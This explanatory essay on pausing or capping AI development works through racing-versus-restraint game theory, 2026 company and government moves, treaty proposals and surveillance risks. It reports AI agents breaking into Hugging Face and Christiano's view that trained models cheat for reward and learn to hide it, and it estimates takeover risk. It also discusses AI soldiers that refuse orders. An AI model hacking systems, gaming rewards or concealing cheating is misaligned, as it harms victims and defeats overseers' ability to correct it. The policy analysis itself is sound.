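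A jump might take AI no further than it would have got without a pause. Epoch AI finds that the compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued for three years while algorithmic efficiency tripled annually, the combined gain would be nearly 3,400-fold. If there were a three-year pause instead, and total chip capacity kept growing at its recent rate of 3.3 times a year while efficiency still tripled, the gain available at the end would be about 970-fold. Chip makers would probably also expand less if nobody could use their chips for large runs. The danger is that most of three years' progress could arrive within months, when safety researchers and regulators had seen nothing like the new systems.

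A regulator could reduce this danger by raising the cap gradually. If it doubled the cap every six months from 10^25, nearly three years would pass before developers could train another model with as much computing power as Grok 4, and safety researchers could study each new generation of models before the next arrived. But during those years, many companies would own enough chips to skip several doublings.

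## Would companies and governments keep to a limit?

A company with enough chips to skip several doublings will keep to a cap only if that looks better than breaking it, which depends largely on what its rivals do. Economists study such choices with two-player games. Suppose two developers, or two countries, each decide whether to hold AI at an agreed level or race ahead, with invented scores for each outcome. If both hold back, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 10 for winning and the other gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 4. Any race may also end in a catastrophe that takes 100 points from each side, so a 1 percent chance of catastrophe lowers each side's average score by 1 point, and a 5 percent chance lowers it by 5.

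| What the two sides do | Average scores if the danger is 1 percent | Average scores if the danger is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, the other holds back | Racer 9, other 0 | Racer 5, other −4 |
| Both race | 3 each | −1 each |

At 1 percent, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 9 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back is unreliable here because each side gains by breaking it.

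At 5 percent, a side that trusts the other to hold back should do the same, because holding back gives it 6 and racing gives it 5. A side that expects the other to race should race too, because racing gives it −1 and holding back gives it −4. This is an assurance game, in which both sides want the same outcome but mistrust can keep them racing.

### What changes the game

With these scores, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the danger passes 4 percent. Above that, the more danger a side expects, the less trust it needs. At 5 percent, a side does better to hold back only if it is more than 75 percent sure the other will too. At 10 percent, it has to be only about 33 percent sure. But both sides must believe in the danger. A government that puts it at 1 percent will race whatever its rival does, and a frightened rival's best reply is to race as well. The exception is when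 a second competitor would add more than 3 percentage points to the danger, for instance because both would then cut corners. In that case, the frightened side does better to stay out.

Verification can partly replace fear as a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose inspectors catch 60 percent of secret races early enough for the other side to catch up. A side that cheats then gets 10 points 40 percent of the time and 4 points otherwise, an average of 6.4, or 5.4 after allowing for a 1 percent danger. That is less than the 6 points it would get if both sides kept the agreement, so even two sides that see little danger would keep it if they trusted each other to do the same.

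A bigger prize makes restraint harder. If racing alone is worth 14 points instead of 10, the lone racer gets 9 even at 5 percent, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Talk of recursive self-improvement can therefore make restraint harder as well as easier, because it persuades people both that a race is dangerous and that a lead of a few months could be permanent.

The real race has more than two competitors and lasts for many rounds. Repetition usually helps competitors keep to a limit, because one that cheats this year can expect the others to retaliate next year. It doesn't help if one of them thinks winning this year would end the race.

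### What the companies did in 2026

After its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, for two weeks. It announced the pause on 18 August and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In late September it again paused training of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. These pauses show that a leading company will stop for a while when its own systems alarm it. They are weaker evidence that it would stop before an accident or keep to an agreement to stay stopped.

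In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers would have had little to study, but he thought they now had plenty. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

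Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Inspection comes first because no company will rely on a rival's promise without it. The second step needs governments too, since Amodei expects legal obstacles to some forms of coordination. Competition law is an obvious one, because it treats rivals who agree to produce less as a cartel.

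Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them would protect people from some misuse, but it wouldn't slow the race and would leave each company less sure how far ahead the others were.

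Anthropic then went further and delayed its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage of training, would start in January instead of November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants to better protect the model's parameters from theft and improve the model's alignment, and will wait longer if this work isn't good enough by January. Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others.

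Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) calls this six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so in the game's terms, Anthropic held back a little while a rival raced.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check any of this, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see training begin. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in its October share prospectus, and that the company released new versions of two models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, since false statements there can lead to lawsuits. But the company still can't show its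 rivals that it is holding back, which it would need to do to assure them.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The details that would prove a company is going slowly are often the ones a competitor would most like to know.

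Companies can also make a promise that depends on what others do. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a developer work out how fast it can advance safely and commit to going no faster, except when it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This is a sensible strategy in an assurance game, but without good evidence about everyone's speed, each company can decide that a competitor is less cautious and use the exception.

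Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might get there first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. If the first reason is decisive, he is playing an assurance game and a good treaty should change his mind. If the other two are enough on their own, he would keep building even if everyone else stopped.

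Dave Karpf objects to leaving the matter to Amodei at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for that competition. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep its rivals behind. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it gives the rivals a reason to distrust it.

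### What governments did

On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These might help outsiders find out what a company is doing, but none limits how fast it may develop AI. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

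Trump had rejected a slowdown earlier that month, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Someone who believes that expects to gain enormously from winning, and the larger the expected gain, the greater the danger must be to make holding back worthwhile. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to keep China down and preserve American dominance. The criticism has some basis, since he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such controls make a rival less able to race, but they also make an offer of joint restraint look like a way to lock in a lead.

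The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. The reporting channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't oblige either to build less. Neither government had publicly accepted a limit when the talks were announced.

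Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, objects that a ban would sacrifice lower prices and medical progress. The bill also risks the game's harshest result, because it would stop American companies before any agreement stopped Chinese ones. The bill's immediate problem is getting through Congress, where the Los Angeles Times reports that members have struggled to agree even on weaker rules. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to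 start again.

Amodei's proposed law would allow development to continue under supervision. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it. Government-approved auditors would test the models, and an agency could block training or use that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would hold a cautious company's American competitors to the same rules at the same time, which the company can't do on its own, but it wouldn't bind China.

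### Christiano's case for slowing now

Paul Christiano helped to invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself. In three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which he and Wiblin republished, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals with so much power that people couldn't stop them.

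Paul Christiano's argument starts with the speed of recent progress. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he thinks AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and he asks what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if nobody slows down.

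He also thinks current training methods produce systems that seek high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to hide it better. None of the available remedies is reliable yet. If developers went as fast as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be about even. He says the risk for the next year is closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

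A company might see its models going wrong during this acceleration and want to stop. Christiano fears that it couldn't, because somebody could steal the model or the methods behind it and continue the work. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now and fix their security first, which might take 6 to 12 months, so that they could pause again later, when it matters most.

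The security argument is the strongest here because it doesn't depend on Christiano's probabilities. A lead that a rival can steal isn't worth 10 points to anyone, so even a government that wants to win has a reason to secure the laboratories before they discover much more. The forecasts are less certain, since Christiano says that nobody has a quantitative model or a comparable set of past events, and any number is therefore a personal judgement. He also accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power for experiments.

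Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, about as long as the pause might last, so Chinese developers could catch up if they advanced at full speed throughout. They would probably advance more slowly, because some of their progress comes from copying American methods, and there would be fewer new ones to copy. Nobody has measured how much this would slow them.

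There is also a case for waiting. If companies will tolerate only one long pause, they might learn more by using it on more advanced models. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. Christiano replies that a company with weak security may not be able to wait. He told Patel's audience that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he admits that few people share his view.

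### Limiting the rate of progress

Boaz Barak wants people to remain in control of AI permanently. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress. Unlike a ceiling, a cap lets AI become more capable indefinitely, provided that people have time to adapt. Suppose auditors, courts and safety researchers need six months to learn how to supervise each new generation of models. If a generation arrives every four months, 30 arrive in ten years and people have learned to supervise only 20. If the law allows only one generation every six months, they keep up.

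The cap may be easier to agree on than a ban. Each side gives up only part of a year's progress at a time, and can see whether the other has complied before it gives up more. But somebody has to measure the rate, and a company could keep its best model secret or make many improvements that are each too small to count as a new generation. And if supervision gets harder as models improve, six months will not always be enough.

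Amodei's waiting period is a modest version of the same idea. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. He wants a law that makes every leading developer wait about 60 to 90 days and lets an agency extend the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could also get longer.

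The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days. Six waits under the proposed law would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year that Amodei hopes for. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

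### Plans for a lasting limit

MIRI's draft treaty and *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would have governments ban superintelligence and inspect each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, would rely on threats instead.

| Plan | Who signs | What it forbids | How others check | What happens to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
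| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States and China first, then as many countries as possible | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that would undermine the limit | Inspectors, registers of chips, intelligence services and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then sabotage or force if nothing else works |
| *A Narrow Path* | Each country legislates at home, then joins a treaty | Superintelligence, AI that improves AI, and systems that can escape their controls | National licensing and an international commission | Regulators refuse licences and shut systems down; an international tribunal hears disputes |
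| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Nobody | A bid by one state for dominance through AI | Each state spies on its rivals | Rivals sabotage the project, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The United States alone at first | Superintelligence, and temporarily other advanced AI | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution of the company |

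MIRI's limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's, and the draft allows it to be changed as algorithms improve. Inspectors would also have to watch any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars. This would give the two powers much better assurance than a rule covering only giant data centres, but it would also bring many university laboratories and small companies under inspection.

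ControlAI wants its prohibitions to last 20 years, while scientists learn how to build more powerful AI safely. Its treaty would also create a joint international laboratory and share the results among member countries. That changes the scores as well as the penalties, because a country that stays in the agreement gets more than 6 points, and one that leaves to race alone gives up the shared results. The plan is weakest at the start, when countries are supposed to legislate at home before the treaty can assure them that others will comply.

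Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is the only one of these plans that could work in a prisoner's dilemma without trust or inspectors. If successful sabotage left a lone racer with 1 point instead of 10 in the game with a 1 percent danger, racing alone would be worse than holding back together as long as sabotage succeeded more than a third of the time.

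A threat like this works only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and agree on what counts as dangerous. Satellites can spot a new data centre, but not a better algorithm running in an old one. In nuclear deterrence, a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas here it has to strike first, relying on its spies' reports. A mistake could start the war that the plan is meant to prevent. Sabotage also usually delays a project by only months, so the attacker would have to keep doing it.

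Past treaties give some support to both sides. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous weapons programme after signing it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on medium-range missiles did have inspectors, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in four years. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a forbidden missile. Critics who doubt that AI treaties can work can argue that algorithms resemble germs more than missiles, because a small team can work on them in an ordinary building. Supporters can answer that the largest training runs are still hard to hide.

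Other critics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, think treaties are needless because they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Companies, hospitals and armies change slowly, however capable the models are. On that view, inventing something six months before rivals wouldn't give anyone lasting control of the world, and the best defence is to make society more resilient. If they are right, a country would gain far less by racing alone than Trump thinks, and governments would give up little by accepting an unnecessary limit.

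## Could enforcing a limit create the tyranny it is meant to prevent?

Every plan for a lasting limit requires some people to watch what others do with computers. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known argument for very close surveillance, and it applies to technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

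Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending electricity through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. We were lucky that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He expects that if bombs had been easy to make, hundreds of people would each have destroyed a city.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

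1. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
2. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If one person in a million belongs to that last group, there are about 8,000 of them worldwide. The threat of punishment doesn't deter them. Bostrom thinks that halving their number might reduce the danger by only 5 or 10 percent, because some weapons would need just one willing user. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself. That leaves extremely effective policing and a global authority that can stop any country from opting out.

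He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. At about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Mistakes could be a bigger problem than the cost. If the system caught 99 percent of the 8,000 plotters each year and wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every plotter.

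Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, or that the surveillance would be worth having if it were. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold there, people might never be able to try an alternative. But he also thinks a black ball might leave only days to respond, so a government might have to build the system beforehand and keep it switched off, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system could reduce the danger, though he doesn't know whether this would work in practice.

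He mentions a race to superintelligence only in one of his notes, as a danger created by a few powerful competitors who each have reasons to take the risk. Addressing that danger requires agreements between governments and checks on a few companies. It would require surveillance of ordinary people only if they could build such a system at home.

### Fear as a route to a world state

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks enforcing a limit would be more dangerous than the threat it is meant to prevent. In two novels from the early 1900s, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, the Antichrist takes over the world, but neither author explains convincingly how. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, an interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel suggests that the Antichrist would do it by talking constantly about Armageddon. People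 who would otherwise reject a world surveillance state might accept one from a leader who promises "peace and safety" if they are frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI.

Thiel argues that Bostrom's argument leads to tyranny. To stop everyone from programming dangerous AI, he says, a government would have to monitor every keystroke, and a world state would be like East Germany with nowhere to escape to. Deseret News (2025) quotes him applying this criticism to "global compute governance". In *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he says such governance "sounds even worse" than the danger it is supposed to prevent. In July 2026, he and Wolfe wrote in *The Pope and the Antichrist* of a "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the apocalypse.

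Critics have pointed to Peter Thiel's interests. Fortune (2026) observes that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him, and The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* replies that Thiel himself is preoccupied with apocalypse and surveillance. These criticisms are a reason to check his argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

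Fear of nuclear weapons didn't produce a world state, so fear of AI may not either. In 1946, after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, the American film *One World or None* presented those as the only two choices. The fear lasted for decades, yet the United Nations never became a world government, and the nuclear powers agreed to only limited disarmament.

Fear has done more to increase governments' power over their own citizens than to create global governance. Bostrom himself sees much faster progress in states' ability to monitor people than in global governance. Several national police states therefore seem more likely than a single world one. They could still last a very long time if, as Caplan feared, no free countries were left.

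Thiel also says people should worry more about a world state because hardly anyone does. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is likely. *EA as Antichrist*, a reconstruction of his argument, adds the premises that stagnation leads to conflict over limited resources and that AI is the only likely source of growth in the near future. But Aguirre's plan would leave companies free to sell new drugs and better software, so it wouldn't necessarily cause stagnation.

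A secular version of the objection avoids most of these difficulties. Whoever could decide which computers run would control one of the world's most valuable resources and might use it to stay in power permanently. The risk is greater where democracy is already weakening, and the resulting society could contain so much suffering that some people would consider it worse than extinction. Suppose a strict limit cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10 percent to 4 percent but raises the chance of permanent tyranny from 2 percent to 5 percent. The total danger falls from about 12 percent to about 9 percent. If the limit instead raises the chance of tyranny to 10 percent, the total rises to about 14 percent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but in the second case, anyone who counted only the risk of takeover would wrongly conclude that the limit reduced the total danger.

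### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan worry less about a single dictator than about government powers that grow gradually. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before anyone has shown that harm will occur, burdens those who make a tool rather than those who misuse it, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders.

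Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips relatively modest. But open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so chip controls won't keep dangerous abilities scarce for long. A government determined to keep them scarce would next have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

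They also argue, in their earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that restriction makes society more fragile. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of services will depend on the same ones and share their flaws, much as the many machines running Windows in the 2000s shared flaws that let computer worms spread. Fewer independent researchers could study the models closely. And if someone stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a country that had relied on keeping such models scarce would have little other protection.

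Kapoor and Narayanan would invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes the defences against hackers and viruses that Barak and Buterin also favour, along with early-warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and a free press. As a precedent, they cite programs that search software for flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these programs, yet they came to be used mainly for defence, although teenagers could bring down major websites before defences improved.

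This is a strong case against restriction as a general answer to misuse, but a much weaker one against restricting superintelligence. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that making powerful AI widely available would help if AI is normal technology, but could make an uncontrollable system harder to contain. Resilience can also make enforcement less intrusive. In Bostrom's scheme, a vulnerability ends once people can afford protection against it, so every building with air clean enough to protect against airborne pathogens slightly weakens the case for surveillance.

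Whether limits concentrate power depends on their design. Without limits, AI could still concentrate power in the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, or in someone planning a coup. Licensing three companies to build what nobody else may build would make this worse. A ceiling that applies equally to everyone would reduce the leaders' advantage. But if the government exempts its own military, the ceiling gives the state exclusive access to the best AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe such access as one route to a coup.

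### From chip factories to ideas

Supporters of limits reply that inspecting a few industrial sites has little in common with monitoring citizens. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz calls it nonsense to describe ordinary enforcement of export controls as a "global totalitarian surveillance state", because governments already regulate many other goods this way. He also argues that preparing early would restrict freedom less than improvising in an emergency.

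Nuclear inspection supports this reply. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades without becoming a world government. When inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, governments negotiated wider powers for the agency to visit undeclared sites, but it still can't arrest anyone. It also can't always stop a determined state. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built bombs.

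However, uranium is easier to control than computing power. Governments can watch the uranium that goes into a power station without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips do the users' work directly, so it's hard to see how an inspector could identify the dangerous computations while leaving the others private. How much this matters depends on how widely the limit has to be enforced.

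| What the limit covers | What officials must watch | Who would watch | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | Production and sales | Trade officials | Published totals; appeals to the courts |
| Large data centres | Number of chips, electricity use, size of training runs | National inspectors and those of rival states | Divided authority; inspectors who can't read customers' data |
| Small clusters | Registered machines, and signs of hidden ones | National inspectors and police | Search warrants; public counts of searches |
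| Published models | Releases, downloads and private copies | Regulators, internet companies and police | Laws limited to publication; open court hearings |
| Personal computers | What people run at home | Police and device makers | Warrants for individual searches; none proven for constant monitoring |
| Research | Papers, conversations and travel | Security agencies | Expiry dates and outside review, both weakened by secrecy |

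Enforcing a limit at chip factories means watching few people, most of whom work for large companies. The main danger is favouritism, because a president could deny chips to a company that had criticised him. Published rules and a right of appeal would help, since chip companies can afford lawyers. The dispute over Claude, in which two courts reached opposite results, suggests that courts can check this kind of abuse, but not reliably.

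Inspectors can check large data centres by counting chips and measuring electricity, without seeing what customers do. If rival countries inspect each other, neither has to trust a single world authority. Aguirre's proposed remote "governor" for chips is riskier, because an official who controlled it could switch off an opposition newspaper's computers. To reduce that risk, several independent bodies could share control, and the system could report only the number of operations. Even so, a would-be dictator would want to capture the governor more than any other part of Aguirre's plan.

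Monitoring small clusters would mean inspecting many more sites. A million chips would fill ten data centres of 100,000 chips each, or 62,500 clusters of 16, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty requires monitoring. If two inspectors visited each cluster every three months, and each pair made 200 visits a year, about 2,500 inspectors would be needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs roughly that many people, so employing that many inspectors would not in itself create a police state. Finding unregistered clusters would be more intrusive, because police might have to examine electricity bills, follow anonymous tips and search private buildings. A judge can require good evidence before each search, but the most carefully hidden clusters would leave little evidence.

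A ban on publishing new models would affect relatively few developers, but removing copies that people already have would mean searching private drives. The United States has tried to restrict dangerous information before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to make it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Court rulings and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. These examples suggest that democracies can narrow or reverse such controls, at least while opponents remain free to campaign and sue.

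Controls on personal computers would come close to Thiel's logged keystrokes. They might seem necessary if better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for training so much that someone could break the limit with a single machine. Warrants would give little protection, because the purpose would be to watch everybody rather than particular suspects. Bostrom's divided control might prevent some abuses, but nobody has shown that it works for a whole population, and a government that took over all the bodies sharing control would have a surveillance system ready to use.

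An expiry date may also be a weak safeguard. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave investigators wider access to business records and set the power to expire at the end of 2005. Congress renewed it repeatedly, and it lapsed only in March 2020. From 2006, a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use the power to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the court's orders, and Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. Publicity worked better than the expiry date and the court, which had failed to stop the collection for seven years. A law limiting AI should therefore probably require public reports on every type of search and let a lawyer argue against the government in court.

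Restricting research might affect fewer people than monitoring personal computers, because few people can advance the frontier. But in Bostrom's easy-bomb story, if the American government banned nuclear physics without revealing why, universities would have to close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists would guess the secret and pass it on. Judges and voters couldn't properly assess the ban, because explaining it would spread the dangerous knowledge. Barnett's proposal to restrict AI research and interview leading researchers is much milder. But those researchers are the people best able to tell the public that a limit is no longer necessary or that officials are abusing it, and a government that controls their publications can keep them quiet.

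When enforcement takes place at chip factories and large data centres, the objection is mainly a reason to reject military exemptions and any off-switch that a single office controls. It becomes serious when officials have to look for small, unregistered clusters, because they would then be searching people and businesses with little evidence against them. If enforcement extends to private copies of models, personal computers or research in general, the danger of tyranny could easily be as great as the danger the limit was meant to prevent. A legislature could answer Kapoor and Narayanan by writing into the law that the limit ends before enforcement reaches people's homes. But falling training costs might then end the limit within a few years.

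## Would superintelligence free people from lock-in or complete it?

If a limit ended within a few years and somebody then built superintelligence, people would need other protection against whoever commanded it. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander proposed that aligned AI could provide that protection. He defends handing authority to AI, or handover, when this serves people's interests, but rejects successionism, the view that AI should replace people even against their interests. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he still considers a global AI pause the best plan, though he doubts it will happen.

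### Soldiers loyal to democracy

Alexander's basic argument has five steps:

1. Officials who would like to be tyrants usually can't be, because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to keep order, and both can refuse.
2. Sufficiently powerful AI will probably replace the workers and soldiers. If this doesn't happen by itself, somebody who wants it can help it along.
3. AI soldiers have to take orders from someone, and that person could use them to rule permanently.
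4. Dividing the authority doesn't solve the problem. If the president, the speaker of the House and the military chiefs must all approve each order, they can agree to share power among themselves.
5. The AI soldiers should therefore be loyal to democracy itself, and refuse any order that would end it.

Alexander adds that defenders of freedom have to stop every attempt at dictatorship, because a dictator needs to succeed only once. If the chance of a successful coup were 0.5 percent a year, it would be about 22 percent over fifty years and 92 percent over five hundred. Countries have recovered from coups in the past, but an AI army might make the first successful one permanent. He can imagine other solutions, such as requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order with personal digital keys, but he doubts anyone will adopt them.

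He calls his own solution "Kemalist AI", after Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The precedent is discouraging. The Turkish army saw itself as the guardian of Atatürk's secular republic, and in 1960 it overthrew an elected government in the republic's name. The new rulers hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes, in 1961, and the army seized power again in 1980. An AI army would also have to decide when an elected government had become a threat to democracy, for instance if a president postponed an election during an epidemic. Turkish politicians eventually reduced their army's power, but nobody could do that to an AI army that was stronger than everyone else and believed it was right.

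AI soldiers wouldn't stop a corrupt politician from winning elections with AI-written propaganda, so Alexander also considers letting an AI run for president. He asks readers whether they would vote against an AI candidate that was wiser and more honest than the human ones and closer to their own political views. He also proposes a parliament in which each citizen is represented by a personal AI. It would learn its owner's opinions and spend thousands of hours negotiating with the other citizens' AIs, and the owner could overrule it at any time. This would leave much more power with the public than an AI president would. But if one company's model ran most of these representatives, a hidden loyalty in it could sway millions of votes at once.

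His final proposal is to let a fully aligned, godlike AI choose the direction of society. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the instruction he would give it: "please arrange the world as you see fit". She thinks he favours this version. She doubts that people could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent. This doubt is more serious here than for the parliament, because people could not correct a mistake later.

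### Who would agree to this?

Alexander sees the state as a provider of services such as public order and help for the poor. If machines can collect rubbish better than people, he sees no reason for people to keep doing it, and he thinks the same about governing. His critics reply that people have a right to govern themselves even if somebody else would do it better.

Amodei made this reply in late November 2026, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees close to him agree that people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* reports that Anthropic disputed this account. Amodei wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions. He said that even if they were right, legitimacy and self-determination would matter more. NDTV Profit's *Dario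 Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

The comparison is a very strong argument against an AI that nobody can remove, but a weaker one against Alexander's AI president, who would have to win an election and could lose the next one. That president would have as much legitimacy as a human one if the next election were fair. But a candidate who can out-argue almost anyone would have an enormous advantage. Its developer might also be able to retrain it while it was in office, so voters who thought they were electing an honest machine might in practice be giving power to the company that made it.

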